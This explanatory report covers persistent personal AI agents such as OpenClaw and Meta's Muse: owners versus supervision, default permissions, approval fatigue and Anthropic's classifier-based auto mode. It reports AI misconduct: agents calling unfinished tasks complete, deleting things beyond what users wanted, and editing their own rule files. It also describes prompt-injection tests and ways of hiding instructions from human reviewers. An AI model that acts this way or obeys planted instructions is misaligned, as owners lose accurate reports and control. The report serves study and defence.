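# Personal AI agents that have owners but little supervision

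## What does it mean for an AI agent to be owned but unsupervised?

A personal AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools in a loop to act for one person. It can read its owner's email, fill in web forms, move files, run commands and, if the owner allows it, spend money. Since early 2026, many people have set one up and left it running day and night. Some agents are self-hosted, meaning the software runs on the owner's computer or a rented server and usually calls a provider's model. Others are hosted, meaning they run on the computers of a company such as Meta, Google or OpenAI. In both cases, the owner is the person who sets the agent up, pays for it and can stop it. The owner does not have to watch what the agent does while it works, so it can run unsupervised for days at a time.

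### From chatbot to persistent agent

A chatbot replies to a message and stops, and its reply affects the world only if a person reads it and acts on it. In an agent, the software around the model carries out part of the model's output as actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the software developer Simon Willison's definition, that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that the model can call, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or writes a file. The paper's worked example is a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

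1. The software receives the message and assembles a prompt from the request, the chat history, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a request to call the weather tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the list of messages.
3. The model receives the longer list and outputs its next request, to write the figures into a file. The software runs that too.
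4. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, or when the software reaches a maximum number of steps. The user then gets a final message.

The model only produces text. The surrounding software and the permissions that software holds make it an agent, so the same model can be a chatbot in one program and an agent in another.

Memory, a timer and standing permissions turn this loop into a persistent agent, which keeps running, remembers across sessions and starts work without being asked. OpenClaw, the open-source program that made such agents popular, keeps its memory in text files. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), the software loads files on memory, identity and skills (add-ons that give the agent new abilities) into the model's context at every session, and the agent updates those files as it works. The files include the agent's own operating instructions,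 so by May it may be following different instructions from the ones its owner wrote in February.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory, describes a timer called the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, the software prompts the model to go through a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software hides from the owner's chat. Owners can also schedule tasks for set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning.

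A standing permission is one that an owner grants once and that stays in force. Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on that machine. OpenAI's hosted agents, called dots, have finer settings. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that owners can write rules for which actions a dot performs alone, which need approval and which the software blocks. With either kind of agent, a standing permission covers later actions that the owner did not have in mind when granting it.

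*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, also defines them as systems that have lasting state, make plans of several steps, use tools, and can act without a person's approval at each step. It places OpenClaw's design as high as level 4 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where level 1 requires an instruction for every action and level 5 means no human oversight. Shapira and colleagues rated their own OpenClaw agents at only level 2, on a different scale that runs from 0 to 5. The ratings are compatible because *ASTELD* measures how much the software lets an agent do alone, while the other scale measures whether the agent reliably recognises that a task exceeds its competence and hands it back to a person. Shapira and colleagues' agents did not do this reliably, which is a problem when the owner is away.

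Running an agent on a timer does not by itself make it take initiative. People prompted most of what the laboratory agents did, and the agents very rarely used heartbeats to pursue a goal in stages, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling explains some of this, but the pattern held after the researchers upgraded the software. This was one small study of models from early 2026, and companies have since begun to sell initiative as a feature. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent that makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after its owner closes the app. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, a dot without a task does "proactive research" in its owner's connected apps, though OpenAI limits it to reading during that research.

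### Owning, watching and stopping

"Controlling" an agent can mean owning it, watching it, or being able to stop it. An agent can easily have an owner who isn't watching it, or one who is watching but couldn't stop it.

A person still owns an agent while asleep, because ownership depends on authority over the agent. Shapira and colleagues define the owner as the person who first configures the agent, has administrative control and keeps the authority to change or revoke its permissions. They distinguish the owner from the provider, which supplies the model, and from non-owners, who may be able to send the agent messages but have no authority over it. When a company hosts the agent, it shares some of the owner's control. The user of a Muse agent decides which accounts it can reach and can disconnect them, but Meta runs the machine, so both the user and Meta can halt the agent.

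Supervision means that the owner actually watches what the agent does and is ready to stop it. One form is requiring the agent to ask for approval. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes Gemini Spark, Google's hosted agent, as asking before it spends money or sends emails, and Muse does much the same. *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, by Shivam, notes that it is still difficult to choose which actions should need approval. Another form is keeping records. Meta promises a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, which is useful to an owner who opens it. An owner who reads every message may still miss a good deal. Pirch and colleagues explain that the messaging channel and the settings determine how much of an agent's working transcript reaches the user. In several of the laboratory cases, the agent also reported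 a task as complete when it was not.

To stop an agent, someone must know how, have access to the machine or account, and act in time. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that governance professionals fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to hit the kill switch. The fear is worse when an agent can change or delete data, because nobody may be able to undo the harm. Singapore's government agencies treat watching an agent and stopping it as separate duties in their November 2026 guidance on personal agents. CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* lists both: owners should keep control over important actions and understand how to revoke access. An owner who knows how to revoke access but doesn't watch the agent may not know when to stop it.

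*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by OpenClaw users, defines "meaningful human control" as requiring that an agent remain responsive to human reasons and that its outcomes remain traceable to responsible people. A neglected agent with a known owner meets the traceability condition, but it is responsive to its owner's reasons only when the owner is paying attention.

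Four cases follow from these distinctions.

| Case | Owner | Who watches | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed agent | Named, with a written purpose | The owner, regularly | The owner; it also stops on an expiry date |
| Loosely held agent | Known | Rarely anyone | The owner, on noticing a reason to |
| Abandoned agent | Dead, gone or forgetful | Nobody | Whoever still controls the machine, the account or the payments |
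| Deliberately released agent | None, by its maker's intention | Nobody with power over it | Nobody, if the release goes as intended |

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for advanced AI, recommends that a governed agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The recommendation appears in a discussion of banks, hospitals, ministries and other organisations. Meta's and Google's launch texts for their consumer agents describe permissions and approvals but no expiry date.

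In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used Python plotting library, described people who give AI agents initial personalities and let them run on their computers and across the internet "with free rein". 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things* quotes the passage.

Abandonment has been studied less. *Who Can Say No?* argues that an agent keeps running after the person has moved on because it stores its instruction without the purpose behind it. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while only a fifth had a set way to retire old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, the paper itself calls the figures rough, and they concern organisations, so they show only that people lose track of agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive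 their owners, suggests that with nobody monitoring or correcting an agent, drift in its behaviour might go undetected and compound while markets, hostile strangers and social platforms continue to shape what it does. The paper argues that proposed rules for agents presume a responsible person who "persists, watches, and can be found".

A governed agent becomes loosely held when its owner stops checking on it, and a loosely held agent becomes abandoned when its owner forgets it or dies. Both changes can happen without anyone deciding on them, unlike deliberate release.

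### A short chronology

AutoGPT, which appeared in 2023, was among the first widely discussed programs to give a language model tools and let it pursue a user's goal. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, such programs needed a lot of human help. Pirch and colleagues say that longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better tool use made it practical to leave agents alone for longer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (17 July 2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that completed tasks on its own computer, though still at the user's request.

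OpenClaw began as a "weekend project", in the words of its developer, Peter Steinberger (Binns, 2026). Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's version history. The first entry, dated 24 November 2025, is for Warelay, a tool that relayed WhatsApp messages. By 19 December the description read "Personal AI Assistant", and after using the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, the program became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. At the start of February Binns counted over 140,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and by May the count had passed 360,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than the number of agents running. Krebs on Security (2026) observed in March that OpenClaw was most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life.

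Shea-Blymyer, an expert, told Fortune (2026) in February that it was good that hobbyists were trying the software first, because people would learn a lot from them. The large companies followed within months. Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May 2026, and Gizmodo (2026) presented it as an answer to OpenClaw. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, though this again doesn't measure how many agents are in use.

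OpenAI announced dots on 29 September for subscribers to two of its paid plans. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that, a day earlier, an OpenAI safety executive had said the company was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Dots run on that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In November Muse reached Britain, and Meta again stressed approval of important actions in *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026). That month OpenAI also let owners connect one dot to several of their own computers, as ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported, which blurs the line between hosted and self-hosted agents.

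### Rogue behaviour and the claim to be tested

A rogue agent pursues its own course against its owner's wishes, and the owner cannot readily stop it. The press uses the word "rogue" more loosely. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) applies it to an agent that flooded its owner, his wife and other contacts with texts. That agent acted against its owner's wishes, but whether it was rogue in the stricter sense depends on how easily he could shut it off.

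Neither condition requires malice or consciousness. A misread instruction, a corrupted memory file or a command a stranger planted in an email could be enough. Shapira and colleagues use words such as "believed" and "refused" only for observable behaviour and the agents' own reports, and make no claim about inner experience. "Pursues its own course" has the same limited meaning here.

The claim to be tested is that rogue behaviour is more likely to start with many barely supervised agents than with a few agents released on purpose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns against assuming that AI systems without an identifiable owner will exist only for cybercrime and spam. Its example is an AI that people come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and might keep relying on after its owner is gone. This makes an innocent origin plausible, but it doesn't show whether such origins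 are more common than deliberate release.

If a group has N agents and each has a chance p of going rogue within a year, the expected number of rogue agents from that group is N × p. The claim is that this number is larger for loosely held agents than for deliberately released ones. To use invented figures, a million loosely held agents with a one in ten thousand chance each would yield an expected hundred rogue agents a year, so the claim would hold if deliberate releases produced fewer than a hundred. This comparison leaves out how much damage each rogue agent does, which could be greater if its maker equipped it to survive.

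A strict definition of "rogue" would exclude an agent that does the harm its maker released it to do, because the agent is not acting against its maker's wishes. That exclusion would make the claim true by definition, so a fair test counts a released agent as rogue once nobody can readily stop it, whatever its maker intended.

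## How do self-hosted personal agents work, and what are they allowed to do?

OpenClaw has public documentation of how it works, and several other self-hosted agents build on it or copy its files. Its developers changed some of its safety settings during 2026, so a description that was right in January could be wrong by July.

The central part of an OpenClaw installation is the gateway, a program that stays running on the owner's computer or rented server. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, describes the gateway as a link between messaging apps and an AI coding agent with its own workspace, files and memory.

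### One message, step by step

Suppose an owner on a train asks the agent over WhatsApp which files take up the most space on their home computer. According to the July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security* guide, roughly the following happens.

1. The gateway receives the message and checks the sender. It recognises the owner's number and lets the message through. A stranger would get a pairing code, and the gateway would ignore the stranger's messages until the owner approved that code.
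2. The gateway assigns the message to a session, which is a conversation with its own history. The basic configuration puts all direct messages into one main session, so that the owner can start on a phone and carry on at a laptop. The setup program gives each sender a separate session instead.
3. The software assembles the context, as in the weather example, and includes the agent's instruction and memory files. By default it also includes quoted messages and thread history, whoever wrote them.
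4. The gateway sends the context to the model, usually over the internet to a provider. The model returns a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that lists files by size.
5. The gateway compares the request with the owner's rules for commands. On default settings it then runs the command at once, directly on the computer.
6. The command's output goes back to the model, which may request another command or write an answer. The gateway sends the answer to WhatsApp and keeps a transcript on disk.

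The check on senders does not cover everything the model reads. A web page, email or quoted remark can contain instructions from someone who cannot message the agent directly, and the model may treat them as its owner's. This is called prompt injection. OpenClaw labels much outside text as untrusted, but its developers describe such labels as soft guidance. For enforcement, they rely on limits on the agent's tools, approvals and sandboxing, which means running commands in an isolated environment.

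The gateway can also run commands on other machines that the owner has paired with it, such as a Mac. The owner approves each machine once, when pairing it, and pairing does not add a check on each command.

### The files that make an agent persist

The text files that OpenClaw loads at every session include AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, the personality file. OpenClaw recommends using AGENTS.md for operating rules and SOUL.md for voice, stance and style.

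OpenClaw's default SOUL.md tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve" and that it should update the file as it learns who it is. It also tells the agent to inform the user of any change, but this instruction is only a sentence in the same file that the agent can edit. OpenClaw also offers owners a ready-made "Molty prompt", which tells the agent to rewrite SOUL.md with strong opinions and delete every rule that sounds corporate.

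The default SOUL.md covers conduct as well as style, including rules to keep private things out of public spaces and to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. An agent allowed to edit its personality can therefore also edit some of its limits.

OpenClaw guards its settings more closely. Its built-in configuration tool lets the agent make only a short list of low-risk changes, such as how much the model reasons before it answers, and blocks changes to the rules on approving commands. But an agent with an unrestricted shell could probably change the settings file with a shell command. OpenClaw's audit program checks for a similar weakness, in which an owner has denied the agent its file-editing tools but left the shell open. Turning on the sandbox should help protect both kinds of file, since by default it keeps the agent's tools out of its real workspace.

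An agent that runs for weeks will also fill its model's context window. The software then performs compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent messages word for word, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*. The April 2026 edition adds that this happens automatically by default, after a reminder to the agent to save important notes. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

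Compaction can lose instructions. If an owner wrote "never delete anything without asking me" three weeks ago and the summary omits it, the sentence remains in the transcript but no longer affects what the agent does. The reminder to save notes helps only if the model treats that instruction as important. Putting the rule in AGENTS.md avoids this problem because the software reloads that file. A technical limit on the delete command is safer, since it works regardless of what the model has read.

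### How the agent starts work by itself

For most of 2026, each heartbeat was a turn in the agent's main session, so the model's input included the owner's recent conversation. Heartbeats usually ran every half hour, or every hour if the owner had connected the agent through an Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's July documentation.

Before version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw sent heartbeat messages to the last contact by default, and some leaked into Discord and other direct chats. That version changed the default to sending them nowhere (OpenClaw release notes, 2026). An owner who kept the new default could have an agent running 48 times a day without any heartbeat messages reaching a chat app.

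By late November the project had replaced the separate heartbeat mechanism with an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check", as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains. The job still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, but it waits until the agent is idle and reports to the owner's direct messages. If the owner deletes the job, restarting the gateway does not restore it. The software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist file that many guides from early 2026 tell owners to write.

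Owners can schedule other jobs, and so can the agent, using a scheduling tool that creates jobs that continue after the conversation ends. OpenClaw's developers advise denying this tool to any agent that handles untrusted material, and the software always withholds it from senders other than the owner. A permission attached to a recurring job can last a long time unnoticed. Since release 2026.8.1, in August, OpenClaw's approvals page has listed these permissions, showing the exact command and how often the job has used it. The owner can revoke the permission so that the next run needs approval again.

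### Skills and plugins

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with code. OpenClaw can load a changed skill mid-session, on the agent's next turn. Plugins run inside the gateway itself. The developers tell owners to treat both as trusted code, so installing one from a stranger amounts to running the stranger's program.

The project's checks on new add-ons have changed. Release 2026.3.31 blocked installation by default when a built-in scan found critically dangerous code (OpenClaw, 2026). The July *Security* guide states that the software does not do this for plugins and leaves owners to write an installation policy. An owner who has read only the March release notes might still expect a scan.

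### What the defaults permit

A fresh installation restricts who can reach the agent much more than it restricts what the agent can do. The October edition of OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative, which is a fair description of the limits on outside access.

| Control | Default setting | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Network binding | Only programs on the same machine can connect. Container images (ready-packaged copies) accept outside connections | OpenClaw, October 2026 |
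| Authentication | Required. Setup creates an access token, and the gateway refuses connections if no login method exists | OpenClaw, July 2026 |
| Shell access | On, and able to run any kind of command | OpenClaw, July 2026 |
| Sandboxing | Off until the owner turns it on | OpenClaw, July 2026 |
| Approval of commands | No prompts | OpenClaw, July 2026 |
| Who may message the agent | Most chat apps give strangers a pairing code. Groups must be on a list. A few workplace channels trust every member | OpenClaw, October 2026 |
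| Where the agent may send messages | Any conversation or chat service it can use | OpenClaw, October 2026 |

The row on approvals has changed most. In January, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) compared approvals to a safety interlock and stated that the software would refuse any command that needed permission if it could not ask anyone. The April edition described running commands without prompts as "now the default host behavior", and the version shipped in May kept that default. The developers call this "intentional UX" (a deliberate choice about user experience) for an owner who trusts the agent. The July edition still had the interlock sentence at the top.

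The July edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes for owners who want more control. The software can block all commands, run only those on an approved list, ask about any that are not on the list, send unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer before asking a person, or run everything. Even in the strict modes, a command that the owner approves can modify any file it has permission to change. The developers describe approvals as a protection against accidents rather than a barrier between hostile users.

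### What owners change, and why

Many owners loosen the stricter settings for convenience. *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, a commercial guide from OpenClaw Playbook, shows owners how to turn off prompts because "sometimes you just want everything to work". The project made this easier with a single command that applies a preset called "yolo", according to OpenClaw's command reference, which also lists presets called "cautious" and "deny-all". OpenClaw now runs without prompts by default, so owners who want them have to turn them back on.

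Remote access is another reason, because a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine is awkward for someone who rents a server or wants to open the control panel elsewhere. The *Quick start* from E2B, a company that rents out sandboxed computers, has users open the gateway to the network and switch off the check on which devices may connect. The setup still requires a token, but the sample code uses a fixed, published one if the user does not supply their own. OpenClaw's May guidance calls switching off the device check a "severe security downgrade", for emergencies only. Running the agent on E2B's rented machines protects customers' own computers but not the accounts they connect to the agent.

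Some changes are meant to save money, since every heartbeat requires a model call. One user's runbook, digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, cuts the cost by running heartbeats in an isolated session with a short context. The model then works without the main conversation, so its context may not include a restriction that the owner gave only there.

Security guides, by contrast, advise owners to restrict what their agents can access. The login company Auth0 starts its checklist with turning on the sandbox and giving the agent one project folder rather than the whole home directory. These guides don't measure how many owners follow their advice.

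### Tests of the safeguards

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested how OpenClaw responds to attempted misuse. Their 47 attack scenarios included disguised commands, malicious files, attempts to read files outside the agent's folder and requests for administrator rights. They ran each scenario on six models for up to three conversational turns, and simulated the most dangerous operations. They counted a scenario as defended if the attack failed, whether the model refused or software stopped it.

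The researchers ran everything twice, the second time with a layer they had built between the model and its tools. The layer let known safe commands through, looked for suspicious patterns and intentions, and held anything of medium risk or above until a person approved it.

| Model | Defended without the added layer | Defended with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
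| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Adding a human-approval layer stopped 18 more attacks in 282 runs, which raised the average defence rate across models from about 45 to 51 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 17 to 83 per cent without the layer and from 19 to 92 per cent with it. The paper's abstract puts the 17 per cent figure close to the 19 to 92 per cent range, which can make the improvement look larger than it was.

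The abstract's 17 per cent is the average for one type of attack, escaping from the agent's folder, and happens to equal DeepSeek's overall score. Only three of the 47 scenarios were of this type, so the average rests on very few runs. In the first run, the test set-up logged attempts to leave the folder but did not block them. It measured whether a model would decline to open a file elsewhere on the computer, but OpenClaw's default settings leave the sandbox off and allow the agent to open such files.

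No person sat at the approval prompt in these tests, either. Shan and colleagues leave trials with real human operators to future work, so their results cannot show whether an owner would spot a bad request among many harmless ones. They also wrote both the attacks and the patterns meant to catch them, which may make the added layer look more effective than it is.

The gap between models holds up despite these doubts. The best and worst models differed by 66 percentage points, while the added layer raised scores by 2 to 17. In one scenario, the researchers asked the agent to summarise a file that hid an order to send private data to an outside server. Claude and Qwen refused the order in both runs, GPT's behaviour varied, and Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried it out both times. An OpenClaw owner can pick any of these models, and a cheaper one may be a much weaker defence. OpenClaw's developers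 advise using the strongest current model for any agent that has tools. The scores are probably out of date, since the models are from early 2026.

Approval lists have weaknesses that better models do not fix. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research report attacks on two commercial agent products in 2025 in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). In one product, they could hide instructions from the person reviewing a request while the agent still read them. They also found ways to make permitted commands start forbidden ones. They concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary.

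### Other self-hosted agents

Several alternatives start from OpenClaw and change its defaults. KiloClaw, from the company Kilo, refuses every command on the host machine until the owner lists the ones to permit, according to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It was also meant to tighten the check on devices that open the control panel, but NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls* says the standard setup currently skips that check so that owners can open the panel immediately.

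Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has a similar design but a narrower heartbeat. The owner gives one conversation a recurring instruction, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes, and the software repeats it whenever that conversation is idle, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. Hermes can also import an OpenClaw agent's personality file, memories, skills and list of approved commands, according to Nous Research's migration guide. An owner who switches programs can carry over old permissions without reviewing them.

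### What passes to the provider in a hosted agent

The companies behind Muse, dots and Gemini Spark make most of the decisions that OpenClaw leaves to its owner. They choose the model, run the computer, maintain the software and secure the control panel. Model choice may matter most, given how much the results of Shan and colleagues depended on it. OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which keeps dots on an earlier model. OpenClaw owners don't have to accept that kind of control, but they can't rely on it either.

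The owner still decides which accounts the agent can reach. By default, Gemini Spark and Muse ask before they spend money or send an email, but OpenClaw does not, so the typical hosted agent has more cautious defaults. A dot can also reach files outside the company's machines if its owner has connected it to a home computer.

The owner of a self-hosted agent can open its personality file, read the transcripts on disk, change any setting and unplug the machine. The user of a hosted agent depends on the records the provider chooses to show and on the provider's stop button, although the provider can also halt agents whose owners are not watching. Company control does not guarantee good security. Eykholt and colleagues found that the two commercial products had weaknesses similar to those of open-source agents, despite stricter development and review.

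### Whom OpenClaw is for

OpenClaw began as Steinberger's weekend project, and its May 2026 guidance still calls it "both a product and an experiment". The guidance warns owners that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advises them to start with the least access that works and widen it as they gain confidence.

The intended user is one person, or a group whose members trust each other, running a gateway on their own machine. The developers do not support sharing one gateway among people who might be hostile to each other, because everyone who can message an agent can use its permissions. They advise companies to use a dedicated machine that isn't signed in to any personal Apple or Google accounts. They also warn against giving tools or an untrusted inbox to an agent that runs on an older or smaller model. They provide an audit command to run after every settings change.

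The software does not enforce most of these warnings. The developers also don't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. They accept a report only if the researcher shows that the attack got past a login, a policy or a sandbox. A default installation has the sandbox off and no approval prompts, so a malicious email may have no such barrier to get past unless the owner adds one.

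## How closely do individuals watch their agents?

OpenClaw's default settings don't require the owner to approve anything, so supervision depends on how often the owner chooses to look. No one appears to have published measurements of this for persistent agents. The best data on how people supervise agents concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users approved nearly every permission request, and many turned off some or all of the requests.

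### Why people stop reading requests

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving an agent's requests without reading them, because there are so many. Most requests are harmless, so reading them takes time but rarely changes the outcome, and people gradually do less of it. When a bad approval causes harm that the owner doesn't notice, they don't learn to read more carefully.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, which works out to one harmful request every five days, or 73 a year. At 20 seconds each, reading all the requests would take more than an hour a day, and on about four days in five none would be harmful. Suppose also that the owner catches 90 per cent of harmful requests at first, and that this falls steadily to 10 per cent over the first month and stays there. Three of the six harmful requests in the first month would get through, as would about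 60 of the 67 in the other eleven months.

| How the owner reviews requests | Harmful requests that get through in a year, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Catches 90% all year | 7 |
| Falls from 90% to 10% in the first month | 63 |
| Catches 10% all year | 66 |
| Reviews only the 20 riskiest requests a day and catches 90% of the harmful ones | 14 |

The last row assumes that the 20 requests include nine in ten of the harmful ones, and that the software runs the other 180 without asking. Under those assumptions, the owner does much better than a tired owner who sees all 200. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about coding agents, reasoning that human attention is limited and each request uses some of it, so a guard that asks more often can be less safe. It is hard to build software that can pick out the right 20 requests.

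Reading approval prompts carefully doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, points out that the prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reported incidents.

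Some software also offers to remember an approval, so one given out of fatigue can become a standing permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. How closely people looked also depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how rushed they were and what could go wrong. The single attention rate in the example above is therefore a simplification.

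### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software calls Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could examine only single tool calls on the API. Privacy rules prevented them from reading much of the material, so they used Claude to classify it.

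Among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of interactive sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026.

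These figures could mean that experienced users supervise their agents less, or that they supervise them differently. The share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically doubles with experience, and in those sessions users no longer check any action before it happens. Anthropic favors the second interpretation, that experienced users stop vetting each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because users who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more.

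Interruptions show that users were present and following the work, but not that they would have caught a harmful action. In a large sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. In other cases, they had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

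The comparison between new and experienced users may also reflect differences between the people in each group. Reaching 750 sessions in the five months between the sign-up date and publication would take about five sessions a day, so the most experienced users were unusually heavy users, who may have preferred less checking from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

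To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions each kind of supervisor catches. Anthropic later measured this for people who approve requests one by one, but not for people who watch and interrupt. Interrupting also requires being present. A programmer at a terminal can halt a 45-minute turn, but the owner of a persistent agent may be asleep while it runs. Even if Anthropic's reading is right for programmers, it would not apply to an agent that works between its owner's visits.

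The agent can also bring a person back into the task by asking a question, though this helps only if someone is there to answer. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### Turning the requests off

A permission-bypass mode lets an agent act without asking for approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has one called Full Access. Claude Code users originally turned the mode on with a command containing the words "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using the mode outside isolated environments, but also explains that it appeals to users because the old default settings did not let them start a large task and walk away.

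Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes several modes, which range from asking the user about nearly everything to asking about almost nothing. The main modes differ most when nobody is at the keyboard.

| Mode | With the user present | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, commands and network access | Refuses anything that needs approval, unless the user permitted it in advance |
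| Auto | A second model reviews actions in place of the user | Blocks what the second model rejects and carries on |
| Don't ask | Refuses anything that would need a prompt | The same |
| Bypass | Runs nearly everything at once | The same |

A few actions, such as deleting critical folders, trigger a prompt or a refusal even in bypass mode, although users can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletions. Rules that forbid a specific command still apply.

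Many people use the loosest settings. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. As of June, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Users with such rules may feel well protected because they still get prompts about other actions, even though the most powerful kind of action runs unchecked.

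In the study of damaged files, weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users accepted the risk of bypass mode to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The study started from reports of damage, so it can't show how often unsupervised sessions go wrong.

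### A second model as the approver

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to bypassing permissions. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

1. The software permits read-only actions, edits to files inside the project folder, and commands that the user has specifically allowed. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every Python script.
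2. It sends any other action to a classifier, which is a separate model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the text of web pages and files, which might contain planted instructions.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case at more length before deciding.
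4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, for example by deleting things it judged to be in the way. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for this last group could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

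In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a set of proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skip permissions, but arguably a step back for people who carefully review every action.

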